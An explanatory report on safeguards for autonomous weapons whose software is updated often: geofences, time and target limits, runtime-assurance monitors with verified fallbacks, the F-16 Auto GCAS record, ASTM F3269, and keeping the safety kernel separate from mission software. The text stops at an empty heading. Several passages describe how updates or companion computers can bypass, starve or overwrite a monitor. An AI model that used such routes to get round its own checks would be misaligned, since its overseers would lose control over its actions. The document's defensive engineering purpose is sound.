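# Runtime assurance and hard-coded limits as safeguards for frequently updated autonomous weapons

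## What the safeguards are and why frequent updates matter

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Militaries have fielded such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends warships, entered service in 1980. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) notes that it searches, tracks and fires without operator input during the engagement. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys radar transmitters, dates from the early 1990s. The software has changed since then. A modern armed drone may navigate and recognise objects with programs that its makers can replace in minutes, and in wartime they have strong reasons to do so often.

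The safeguards are limits that stay in force through every software update. They include a geographic boundary, a time limit on the mission, a list of the only kinds of object the weapon may attack, and a separate checking program that can overrule the targeting software. The safeguards also include records of the software version used in each strike. These records cannot stop a strike, but without them investigators cannot tell which version of the weapon carried it out.

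### Which weapons count as autonomous

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, however sophisticated its electronics, because a human operator watches the video feed, chooses the target and gives the command to strike. If they lose the link to the drone, the attack normally fails.

Homing weapons are closer to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The weapon may still track the target, time the shot and steer itself through the final approach. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone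 that circles until it dives on a target), worked this way. An operator flew the weapon almost to the end, and its guidance could pursue the chosen target even after the link dropped.

Under the Department of Defense directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A weapon sent to find and destroy any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous, even though a person specified the model. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) reached much the same position. In a UN transcript of its closing session in September 2026, the chair distinguishes a grouping that the attackers have determined from a class within which the system picks its own targets. Only the first can take a weapon out of the autonomous category. A target whitelist, meaning a list of the only classes of object a weapon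 may attack, therefore restricts an autonomous weapon but does not make it non-autonomous.

Even a well-chosen group of targets can disperse before the weapons reach it. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm launched against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the swarm then searches for them one by one, it is doubtful that a person still chose the targets, and a boundary around the search area does not resolve that doubt.

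The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon refers to what the weapon is intended to do. The UN chair recorded that the group's characterization depends instead on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had declined to adopt wording based on the system's purpose. Under a capability test, a software update can move a drone from one category to the other even if its airframe, warhead and crew stay the same.

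### Kinds of limit, and where a limit can live

A limit is a bound on where, when, against what or how often a weapon may act. A limit on place is usually a geofence, a boundary on a map that the vehicle must stay inside or outside. A limit on time ends the mission after a set period. The munition may then destroy itself, make itself inoperable, or become inert when its battery runs out. A target whitelist limits which classes of target the weapon may attack. A cap on engagements sets how many attacks the weapon may make before a person must authorise more. A drone that explodes on its first target can attack only once, so caps matter mainly for guns, drones that return to base, and swarms. A weapon's envelope is everything that its limits together allow.

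Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. A clock can check elapsed time, and a counter can check the number of engagements. Checking location requires a position fix, which an enemy can jam or falsify. The class of target is the hardest to check because doing so depends on object recognition, which is handled by the same software that is frequently updated.

A second distinction concerns where the limit sits, since that decides who can remove it.

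| Where the limit lives | What it takes to change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Physical work on the weapon | A seeker that responds only to radar emissions |
| Locked firmware (low-level software on a chip that accepts only authorised replacements) | The manufacturer's digital key, or a way around the lock | A boundary check on its own processor |
| Editable parameter | Access to the settings | A maximum range in a configuration file |
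| Written order | Another order, or disobedience | A rule that an operator approves every strike |

A hard-coded limit is built into a part of the weapon that an ordinary update of the mission software (the guidance, perception and targeting programs) cannot change, such as hardware or locked firmware. A parameter or an order does not qualify, although either may work well as long as everyone respects it.

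A hard-coded limit can still have a value that people change. A geofence has to be changed as an army moves, so a commander can enter a new area before each launch while the mechanism stays locked. The mission software must have no means of rewriting the entry, and whoever installs the next update must not alter it by accident.

Many current restraints are among the weaker ones in the table. According to Just Security, some weapons that can operate with full autonomy are semi-autonomous in service only because of doctrine and policy. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly run a whole mission by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to engage or abort. That restraint came from both system design and standard procedure. The American definition of a homing weapon also relies partly on procedure. A "fire and forget"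 missile counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile might select a different target if the crew launched it carelessly.

### Why testing every version cannot keep pace

The update cycle is the time between one fielded software version and the next. Accounts of the Russia-Ukraine war commonly put it at weeks. That figure is best treated as a working assumption rather than a measurement. The pace surely differs between a small radio fix and a new vehicle-recognition model.

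Jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot, so developers move the pilot's tasks into software. In February 2025, according to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly select and engage targets by itself. In June 2025, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. Once software does this work, opponents have reason to attack it with decoys, camouflage and false signals, and developers have reason to respond by updating it.

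American policy encourages fast updates. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, the Department of Defense requires a demonstration that its makers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, because a weapon that nobody can fix quickly is dangerous. But every fix also produces a version of the software that has not been through the earlier tests.

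Suppose a weapon makes a serious error with probability *p* in each engagement, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no serious errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below *p*, they need that chance to be no more than 0.05, which requires roughly *n* = 3/*p* trials without a serious error. For a rate of one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 trials. Testing a new version every three weeks would take some 140 error-free trials a day, or about 51,000 a year. If one trial goes wrong, the programme needs still more.

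There are two replies, and both help somewhat. The first is that simulation can supply thousands of trials overnight. But its results are only as good as its resemblance to the battlefield, and the feature most likely to be missing is the enemy's latest countermeasure, which is often the reason for the update. The second is that most of a new version is old code, so evidence about the old version should still apply. This is often reasonable for conventional programs with clean internal divisions. It is much less safe for a neural network, because retraining one to recognise a newly camouflaged truck can unintentionally change how it responds to other objects.

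### Verifying a small part once

Engineers can divide the weapon into two parts instead of relying on one test programme to cover all of it. The larger part is the mission software, which they may change as often as the war requires. The smaller part is the safety kernel, a stable set of software and hardware that contains the limits, a monitor and a fallback. The monitor checks whether each proposed action stays within the limits. If it doesn't, the fallback takes over with a verified action, such as turning back or shutting down. Checking a system while it runs and overriding it in this way is called runtime assurance.

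The guarantee is useful because it does not depend on the version of the mission software. If the monitor allows only actions that keep the weapon inside its envelope, and substitutes the fallback for all others, the weapon stays inside the envelope no matter what the mission software proposes, including in versions not yet written. Engineers can therefore verify the kernel once, at length, and spend the few weeks of each update cycle testing how well the new version performs its task.

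A boundary is also usually simpler to check than a decision. A short geometric calculation can show whether a position lies within a polygon, but there may be no way to be certain whether a shape under a tree is a tank.

The argument has several premises, and each can fail. The monitor must judge correctly, and its sensors must give it accurate data. The fallback must still be able to work when the monitor calls for it, so the monitor must act before the system reaches the boundary. The kernel must remain unaltered. Finally, the mission software must be able to reach the motors, control surfaces and warhead only through the monitor, a requirement known as the no-bypass condition. If a developer in a hurry wires the new targeting computer directly to the warhead, the verified monitor will keep running but will be unable to block the computer's commands to the warhead.

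Even if all its assumptions hold, the guarantee is only that the weapon will stay within its limits. A drone confined to a ten-kilometre square can still hit a civilian bus inside that square, and an update can make that more likely without changing any of the limits.

### What policy already asks for

Official policy already includes the idea of limiting what a weapon can do, but it does not require that the limits be impossible for an update to change. The Department of Defense directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, three senior officials verify that the design meets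 the same standard before formal development begins.

Like runtime assurance, the clause sets a condition and a fallback for when the condition fails. It does not specify where the limit must be implemented. A line in the mission software that compares the clock with a mission time would satisfy the wording, and the next update could delete it. The directive does require tests after changes to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded, and a new senior review for versions that differ substantially from the approved one. A deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

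The directive is due for revision. The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces it to November 2012, and the current text took effect in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security which, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), seeks faster adoption and systems that are robust, steerable and controllable. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum orders an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that congressional Democrats are concerned the administration wants to undermine safety protocols and human input. The 90 days ended around the start of September. No revised directive appears to have been made public by early December 2026, though an internal one may exist, so the 2023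 text remains the one to work from.

The UN text went further on paper. The GGE on LAWS meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon and whose parties decide by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December, records provisional agreement that states should:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously;
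- ensure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time;
- ensure that people can deactivate it in good time, or that it incorporates self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanisms;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

All four basic kinds of limit are there, but they are worded as recommendations ("should"). The rule on mission parameters covers only changes that the weapon makes to itself, so it does not stop a developer's routine update from altering the same parameters. That is the more common danger when software changes every few weeks.

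The list then shrank, and by July 2026 the draft had lost the restriction to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained about this in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The group adopted its final report, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening of the text to Russia and the United States, among others. It lists several lost references, including those to design and development and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of "design" matters here because a hard-coded limit is a design decision.

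Some of the measures survived the bargaining. The chair presented the report a week later and said that it still specified how people exercise control and judgment, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting. On the last evening, Türkiye also recorded its interpretation of a paragraph on autonomous functions within "mission parameters" authorised by a human. Public accounts of the bargaining do not establish whether the limits on duration, area and number of engagements survived unchanged.

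The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that the parties instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia held out against the word "negotiate" until 3:30 in the morning, and that by then a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had also been removed.

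## Runtime monitors with a verified fallback controller

A common way to build a safety kernel is the Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, in which a monitor passes control from an unverified controller to a simple verified one when safety is threatened. Its original purpose, as Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues note in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025), was to let engineers safely upgrade control systems during operation. A weapon whose software changes every few weeks poses a similar problem. Researchers still propose the design for new systems. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend it as the runtime safety layer for vehicles that use large general-purpose AI models.

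Most of this engineering work concerns aircraft, cars and robots. It applies fairly directly to steering a weapon, but helps much less in deciding what an armed munition should do after its monitor has overruled the mission software.

### How the switch works

The kernel repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. The mission software proposes a command, such as a bank angle.
2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle would be, and how fast it would be moving, if it carried out that command until the next check.
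3. The monitor works out whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the fallback takes over.

Checking only that the vehicle will still be within its limits a moment from now would be simpler, but it is not enough because vehicles have momentum, and by then it may be too late to correct course (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*). Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

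Engineers therefore work with two sets of states, where a state means the vehicle's position, speed, heading and so on. The safe set contains every state that breaks no limit at that moment. The recoverable set is smaller, and contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the vehicle in the safe set from then on. The car near the wall is in the safe set but outside the recoverable set. (Terms vary. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the "constraint set" and the smaller one the "safe set".)

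Write *x* for the current state, *u* for the proposed command, *F*(*x*, *u*) for the predicted next state and *R* for the recoverable set. The switching condition is then:

> Carry out *u* if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*. Otherwise carry out the fallback's command.

Suppose the vehicle starts in *R*. A command that passes the check leaves it in *R*, and if a command fails, the monitor runs the fallback instead, which keeps the vehicle in *R* by definition. The vehicle therefore never leaves *R*, and because *R* lies inside the safe set, it never breaks a limit. The proof doesn't depend on how the mission software chose *u*, so the guarantee still holds after that software is updated.

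The proof needs more than a correct monitor and a working fallback. For a closely related design, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) adds that the vehicle must start in a recoverable state and that the system must stay within the conditions for which its designers validated it. A launch crew can check a munition's starting state, but the validated conditions are harder to guarantee in a war, because a drone with a damaged wing, or with a heavier warhead than the monitor's model assumes, may turn more slowly than the monitor predicts.

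Designers can calculate the recoverable set in advance and store it, which leaves little work for the onboard computer. For a complicated vehicle this calculation may be intractable, and the usual shortcuts give a set smaller than it needs to be. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback some seconds ahead during flight and check that the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a pattern known to be safe, such as a circle. This works better in changing surroundings, but errors in the model make the simulation less accurate the further ahead it runs.

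The fallback needs verification as much as the monitor does. Maderbacher and colleagues warn that designers often assume the fallback is correct, and that doing so loses the architecture's safety guarantees. Mehmood and colleagues propose a design for fallbacks that are too complex to verify in advance. The backup controller proposes a complete escape plan that begins with the mission software's next command. The monitor simulates the plan and stores it if it passes. If a later plan fails, or the check takes too long, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe even when both controllers are faulty, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the monitor checks correctly. A munition that has to plan a route to a disposal site might need a design like this, which would also require a more powerful computer in the kernel and an accurate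 model of the munition's flight.

A monitor can also be too cautious. Mehmood and colleagues note that safety alone is trivial to achieve, because a monitor can reject every new command. Bansal and colleagues call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. In a weapon, each unnecessary intervention is a lost attack, so the crew has a reason to want the monitor removed.

### A drone flying at a boundary

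For example, a fixed-wing drone might be flying straight at a boundary at 40 metres per second. Its fallback is a level turn at 45 degrees of bank, which starts half a second after the monitor triggers it.

In a level turn, the lift from the wings has to hold the drone up and also pull it round. This gives a turn radius of *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *φ* is the bank angle. By the time the drone has turned through a quarter of a circle and is flying parallel to the boundary, it has moved forward by one radius. With a delay of *t* seconds, the distance it needs is:

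> *d* = *vt* + *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*)

At 40 m/s, a drone heading straight at the boundary gets 20 m closer during the delay and another 163 m closer during the turn, so it needs about 183 m. The safe set extends to the boundary, but for this drone the recoverable set ends about 183 m short of it. If the drone holds the turn, it flies a circle about 326 m across that touches the boundary without crossing it. It can keep circling as long as the circle fits inside the area and the battery lasts.

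Suppose an update raises the speed to 60 m/s. The delay now takes 30 m and the turn takes 367 m, because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed. The total is about 397 m, more than twice the old figure, so a monitor that still switches at 183 m will act too late. The drone will have turned only about 25 degrees when it crosses the boundary, and it will go about 214 m beyond and spend about 14 seconds outside. The monitor is unchanged and works as designed, but the proof no longer applies because it assumed a speed of 40 m/s.

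To fix this, the kernel could measure the speed and recalculate the distance at every check. It could instead cap the speed, which would make speed another limit that an update cannot change. Designers could also use the 397 m distance from the start, but this can waste a lot of space. In a square one kilometre across, a monitor that kept the drone 397 m from every edge would leave it only about 4 per cent of the area.

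Recalculating wastes the least space, but it requires the kernel to have good measurements, including of the wind. If a 10 m/s wind is blowing towards the boundary, the 40 m/s drone needs about 257 m instead of 183 m, because the wind carries it throughout the turn.

The example qualifies the claim by Hobbs and colleagues that engineers do not need to verify the kernel again when the main controller changes. The claim holds for changes in what the software decides to do, but not for changes in how the vehicle moves, such as a higher speed, a heavier payload, a gentler maximum bank or a slower response. Engineers need to re-examine the monitor after an update that affects any of these, unless the kernel itself measures or limits the affected quantity.

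### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Switching is abrupt because the drone flies normally until the last moment and then banks hard. If the mission software steers toward the boundary again as soon as it regains control, the two controllers can alternate rapidly, which engineers call chatter. An alternative is a filter that changes the proposed command only as much as safety requires.

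Many such filters use a control barrier function, written *h*(*x*), which measures how much margin the vehicle has left. It is positive inside the recoverable set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy this inequality:

> ∇*h*(*x*)·*f*(*x*) + ∇*h*(*x*)·*b*(*x*)*u* + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

- *x* is the state of the vehicle and *u* is the command.
- *f*(*x*) is how the state changes by itself, for example because the vehicle is already moving.
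- *b*(*x*) is the effect of a command on the state.
- ∇*h*(*x*), the gradient of *h*, is how the margin responds to a small change in each part of the state.
- *α* is an increasing function, chosen by the designers, that equals zero when the margin is zero.

The terms before *α* add up to the margin's rate of change. The inequality therefore lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all when it reaches zero. The filter picks, from the commands that satisfy the inequality, the one closest to the proposed command, usually by minimising the squared difference between the two.

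In a simple example adapted from Hobbs and colleagues, a ground vehicle approaches a wall and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². At speed *s* it needs *s*²/2 metres to stop, so a suitable margin at distance *d* from the wall is *h* = 2*d* − *s*². The inequality becomes 2*s*(1 + *u*) ≤ *α*(*h*), where *u* ranges from −1 (full braking) to +1 (full acceleration).

If *α*(*h*) = *h* and the vehicle is 10 m from the wall, approaching at 4 m/s, the margin is 4 and *u* can be at most −0.5. If the mission software commands full acceleration, the filter applies half braking instead. A switching monitor that checks ten times a second would let the vehicle accelerate for another 0.2 seconds and then brake fully. At 50 m from the wall, neither the filter nor the monitor would intervene.

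Finding a suitable *h* is the difficult part. Designers must show that in every state inside the set, the vehicle can physically carry out at least one command that satisfies the inequality. Otherwise the filter may have no permitted command to choose.

For weapons, a filter is much better suited to steering during the search phase than to the attack itself. A warhead either detonates or does not, so the filter has no nearby command to substitute. The permitted steering command closest to a rejected one may also not be the least harmful. If a munition is diving at something just outside its boundary, a filter might redirect the dive to a point just inside, where it would hit whatever is there. A monitor that rejects an attack should therefore replace it with a planned abort.

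### The record of the F-16 system

The best evidence that a monitor and fallback can work in military service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, developed by Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Here the unverified controller is the pilot. The system compares the aircraft's predicted escape path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to come within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

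Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was still shouting at him over the radio to recover when the system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in 12 incidents since late 2014. Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, reported the same pilot and aircraft totals in June 2023. The latest public count, from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, was still at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s on 2 December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Either there have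 been no further rescues or the public count is out of date. Israel is about to install the system on its own F-16s. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*, the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths. That is a developer's estimate, and the public count of rescues comes without a count of failures or needless interventions. Still, a dozen recoveries from real emergencies are much stronger evidence than a simulation.

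Much of the design effort went into keeping the system from interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues list its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The developers asked pilots to fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The system also checks its inputs, because a navigation fault could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

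The Auto GCAS record applies only partly to autonomous weapons. Terrain, unlike an adversary, doesn't move or jam sensors, and pulling up is nearly always the right response to an approaching hillside. F-16 pilots can also override the system or turn it off, so it is not a hard-coded limit on them. They tolerate it because it protects their own lives, whereas the crew that launches a munition has no such personal stake in its monitor.

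Two American test aircraft, the X-62A VISTA and a modified Learjet, are closer to autonomous weapons in that they carry experimental autonomy software. Castrejon describes monitors that confine the software to a reduced range of flight conditions. If an aircraft leaves that range, a human takes control. This fallback is sensible with a pilot on board, but nobody can take over a munition that is out of radio range.

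### What ASTM F3269 requires

Civil aviation has a published standard for this design. ASTM International, a standards body, first approved ASTM F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The current version is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The standard was written with uncrewed aircraft in mind and does not specifically address weapons.

The standard calls for four verified components around the unverified one. An input manager checks incoming data for impossible values and for readings that contradict one another. A safety monitor watches the software, the aircraft or both. A switch ensures that exactly one source is in control at any time. One or more recovery functions, called fallbacks here, must always have an output ready and may use only data that the input manager has passed.

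Designers must set two thresholds. The outer one is the limit, and crossing it counts as a failure of the safety system. The inner one triggers the fallback. The gap between them has to be wide enough for the system to detect the problem, choose a fallback, switch to it and complete the recovery. In the drone example the gap is 183 m at 40 m/s. The standard requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery.

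They must also work out the system's coverage. This is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one fallback can deal with it:

> coverage = (all conditions some monitor covers) ∩ (all conditions some fallback covers)

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between the two. Designers must ensure that the system operates only within this overlap, since the standard's assurance does not extend beyond it. This may be the most useful requirement for a weapon. If the designers calculated the coverage for speeds up to 40 m/s, an update that raises the drone's speed to 60 m/s takes it outside that coverage, and they have to redo the analysis.

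One stated benefit of ASTM F3269 is that developers can upgrade the unverified function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. The standard also advises them not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed main function.

The standard recommends partitioning but does not cover how software and hardware fit together, so compliance alone does not establish that the kernel is properly isolated. It also leaves the choice of limits and fallbacks to the designer. When several fallbacks are available, the monitor must have a way to rank them, and the standard suggests picking the one with the lowest-risk outcome. This is good advice for most aircraft, but working out which outcome carries the lowest risk is most of the problem for an armed munition.

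### Choosing a fallback for an armed munition

Many machines have an obvious way to become safe. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car can pull over and stop, and a drone can head for the nearest emergency landing site. Fixed-wing aircraft can fly in separate circles while a human intervenes. A ship's defensive gun can cease fire, though the ship may then be hit.

A typical fixed-wing loitering munition carries explosives and cannot hover or land safely. It can circle only until its battery or fuel runs out, so it has no state in which it will stay safe indefinitely, as the definition of a recoverable set strictly requires. Its designers have to choose how the flight ends and accept the harm that this ending may cause. The US Department of Defense directive's instruction to terminate the engagement or seek operator input still leaves them with this choice, because a munition that terminates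 an engagement is still in the air.

**Aborting and climbing** is the natural response when the monitor rejects an attack in its last seconds, but it works only if the munition is still high enough to pull out of its dive. Suppose a munition dives at 45 degrees, takes half a second to react and can pull 3 g. It will lose about 38 m of height before it levels out if it is flying at 40 m/s, and about 75 m at 60 m/s. Below that height, climbing cannot prevent the impact, and the kernel can only stop the warhead from detonating.

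A successful climb leaves an armed munition in the air with less energy, perhaps in the path of friendly aircraft. The kernel also needs a rule for when to hand back control. Auto GCAS does so as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground, which makes sense when an unconscious pilot may be waking up. But targeting software that has just chosen a forbidden target will probably choose it again, so after an aborted attack the fallback should stay in control until an operator releases it or a condition set before launch is met.

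**Fly to a disposal point.** The commander picks an empty place before launch, and the munition flies there to crash or detonate. The monitor has to end the mission while the munition still has enough endurance for the trip, which takes more than eight minutes at 40 m/s if the disposal point is 20 km away. The munition also needs a reliable position fix to get there, and the jamming that triggered the fallback may have made its position unreliable. The route may cross a village, and people may have moved into the chosen place since the commander last had it checked, especially where civilians are fleeing the fighting.

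**Disarm and crash.** Disarming removes most of the blast danger, but a falling drone can still kill. At 40 m/s a 10 kg munition carries about 8,000 joules, more than twice the energy of a typical rifle bullet as it leaves the barrel. The wreck also contains explosives that a child may pick up or an enemy may reuse. If the fuze cannot return to a safe state once armed, disarming is no longer possible, which is a good reason to arm as late as possible.

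**Ask the operator.** A person may know things that the munition cannot detect, such as that the forces nearby are friendly. But weapons often have autonomous functions because the operator may lose contact. The munition also keeps moving while it waits, covering 400 m in ten seconds at 40 m/s, so it needs somewhere to circle and a rule for what to do if no answer comes. If that rule is to continue the attack, the monitor cannot stop an attack when the operator doesn't answer. Asking the operator is a useful first step but cannot be the only fallback.

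These options work best in sequence. The kernel can block detonation at once, since that takes no time or space. If the munition has enough height, it can climb, circle and call the operator for a fixed period. If nobody answers, it can fly to the disposal point if it has enough energy left, or otherwise disarm and crash where the map shows the fewest people. But each extra step adds more to verify, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that separate fallbacks put a heavier burden on the logic that chooses between them.

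They also describe how two limits can conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and also about to cross a geofence, and climbing to avoid the ground may take it over the boundary. For a munition, that could mean crossing a border with a live warhead, but crashing inside the boundary could mean hitting a town. Someone has to decide before launch which limit takes priority, and the answer may differ between launch sites. It is therefore better for the commander to enter the ranking as a locked setting for each mission than for the manufacturer to fix it permanently.

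## Keeping safety software separate from software that is updated

A verified monitor offers no protection if a faulty update can overwrite it, delay it or send commands around it. Engineers therefore have to stop the mission software from changing the safety kernel's memory or using up the processor time the kernel needs. They also have to ensure that the no-bypass condition holds for both the motors and the warhead. Accidents are as much a concern as sabotage, because an ordinary programming error can write to the wrong part of memory.

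### Three ways to arrange the computers

The most direct arrangement is a separate microcontroller, a small single-chip computer that runs only the safety kernel. Running everything on one computer saves weight and wiring, but it requires a separation kernel, a minimal operating system that divides memory and processor time into partitions. The separation kernel keeps the safety kernel's partition apart from the others but contains no limits itself. A hypervisor does a similar job for whole operating systems, running each in its own virtual machine. Many small drones use a third layout, in which an autopilot board keeps the aircraft flying and a more powerful companion computer directs where it goes.

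| Layout | From targeting decision to motors | From targeting decision to arming circuit | Does the no-bypass condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate microcontroller | Mission computer → microcontroller → motor controllers | Mission computer → microcontroller → fuze | Yes, if no other wire connects the mission computer to either |
| Separation kernel | Mission partition → monitor partition → motor outputs | Mission partition → monitor partition → fuze output | Yes, if only the monitor's partition can use those outputs |
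| Autopilot and companion computer | Companion computer → autopilot → motor controllers | Through the autopilot, or straight from the companion computer | Not by default |

Separation is easiest to inspect when the monitor runs on its own microcontroller, because an engineer can follow the wires on a circuit diagram. Developers usually break this separation for convenience. For example, they may add a programming cable so that the mission computer can install new firmware on the microcontroller, but that cable also lets a bad update erase the monitor. A small microcontroller can check a position against a boundary, but it may be too slow to simulate a long escape route.

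With a separation kernel, an inspector has to check a list of permissions instead of a wiring diagram. In seL4, the best-known example, a program can use a piece of memory or a device only if the system's designers have explicitly granted access. The inspector also has to check the devices that can write to memory without going through the processor. A camera interface or graphics chip with that ability can overwrite the monitor's partition unless the hardware restricts which addresses it can reach.

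Processor time needs separate protection. Schedulers commonly give priority to tasks that run more often. Suppose the mission software runs every 20 milliseconds and takes 10, while the monitor runs every 100 milliseconds and also takes 10. Together they use 60 per cent of the processor, and both finish on time. If an update makes the mission software take the full 20 milliseconds, the monitor never runs, even though its own code is unchanged.

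The usual remedy is a time budget, with the operating system pausing any task that exceeds its share. A budget of 10 milliseconds in every 20 would leave the monitor enough time whatever the update did. But a paused program issues no command. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore reserve part of the budget for a short piece of verified code that sends a safe default command just before the deadline. They tried this on a small indoor drone inside a virtual fence, with hovering as the default. Their own checking program, a mathematical solver whose running time they could not bound, was the part that ran late. When it did, the default command kept the drone inside the fence. For a fixed-wing munition, the default might be a level turn.

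### Why the usual drone layout falls short

Although every steering command passes through the autopilot, as it would through the second computer in the separate-microcontroller layout, the autopilot's normal job is to carry out the companion computer's commands. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, a guide to a widely used open-source autopilot, the companion computer can command anything from a position down to raw thrust and torque. The autopilot requires a signal from it twice a second and takes control back if the signal stops. This detects a companion computer that has crashed, but not one running a bad update, which will keep sending the signal on time and stay in control. PX4 also recommends a radio switch that lets an operator take over, but the switch won't work once a munition has lost its link.

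The cable between the two boards can also carry more than steering commands. The link typically uses MAVLink, a message protocol for small drones. According to the security guidance for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, a connected device can use MAVLink to reach the autopilot's memory card. The card can hold scripts for the autopilot to run and, optionally, new firmware for it to install. Unless the builder restricts the link, the companion computer may be able to alter the software that is supposed to check it. Signing the messages blocks unauthorized senders but not the companion computer, which is authorized to use the link.

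In autopilot manuals, "arming" means enabling the motors, and how a warhead is armed depends on the circuit the builder adds. If the builder connects that circuit to an autopilot output, the autopilot can at least check the command. Connecting it directly to the companion computer is convenient when the targeting program chooses the moment of detonation, but the no-bypass condition then fails for the warhead, even if it holds for the motors.

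Builders can improve the layout by adding a monitor. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes one that the American company Shield AI places between its Hivemind mission software and an aircraft's flight controls, following the ASTM standard. In August 2025, the company tested it on a radio-controlled aeroplane with a companion computer and an ArduPilot autopilot. Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain, and the monitor intervened to prevent the impact. The paper does not state which board ran the monitor, and the no-bypass condition depends on that.

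### The HACMS experiment

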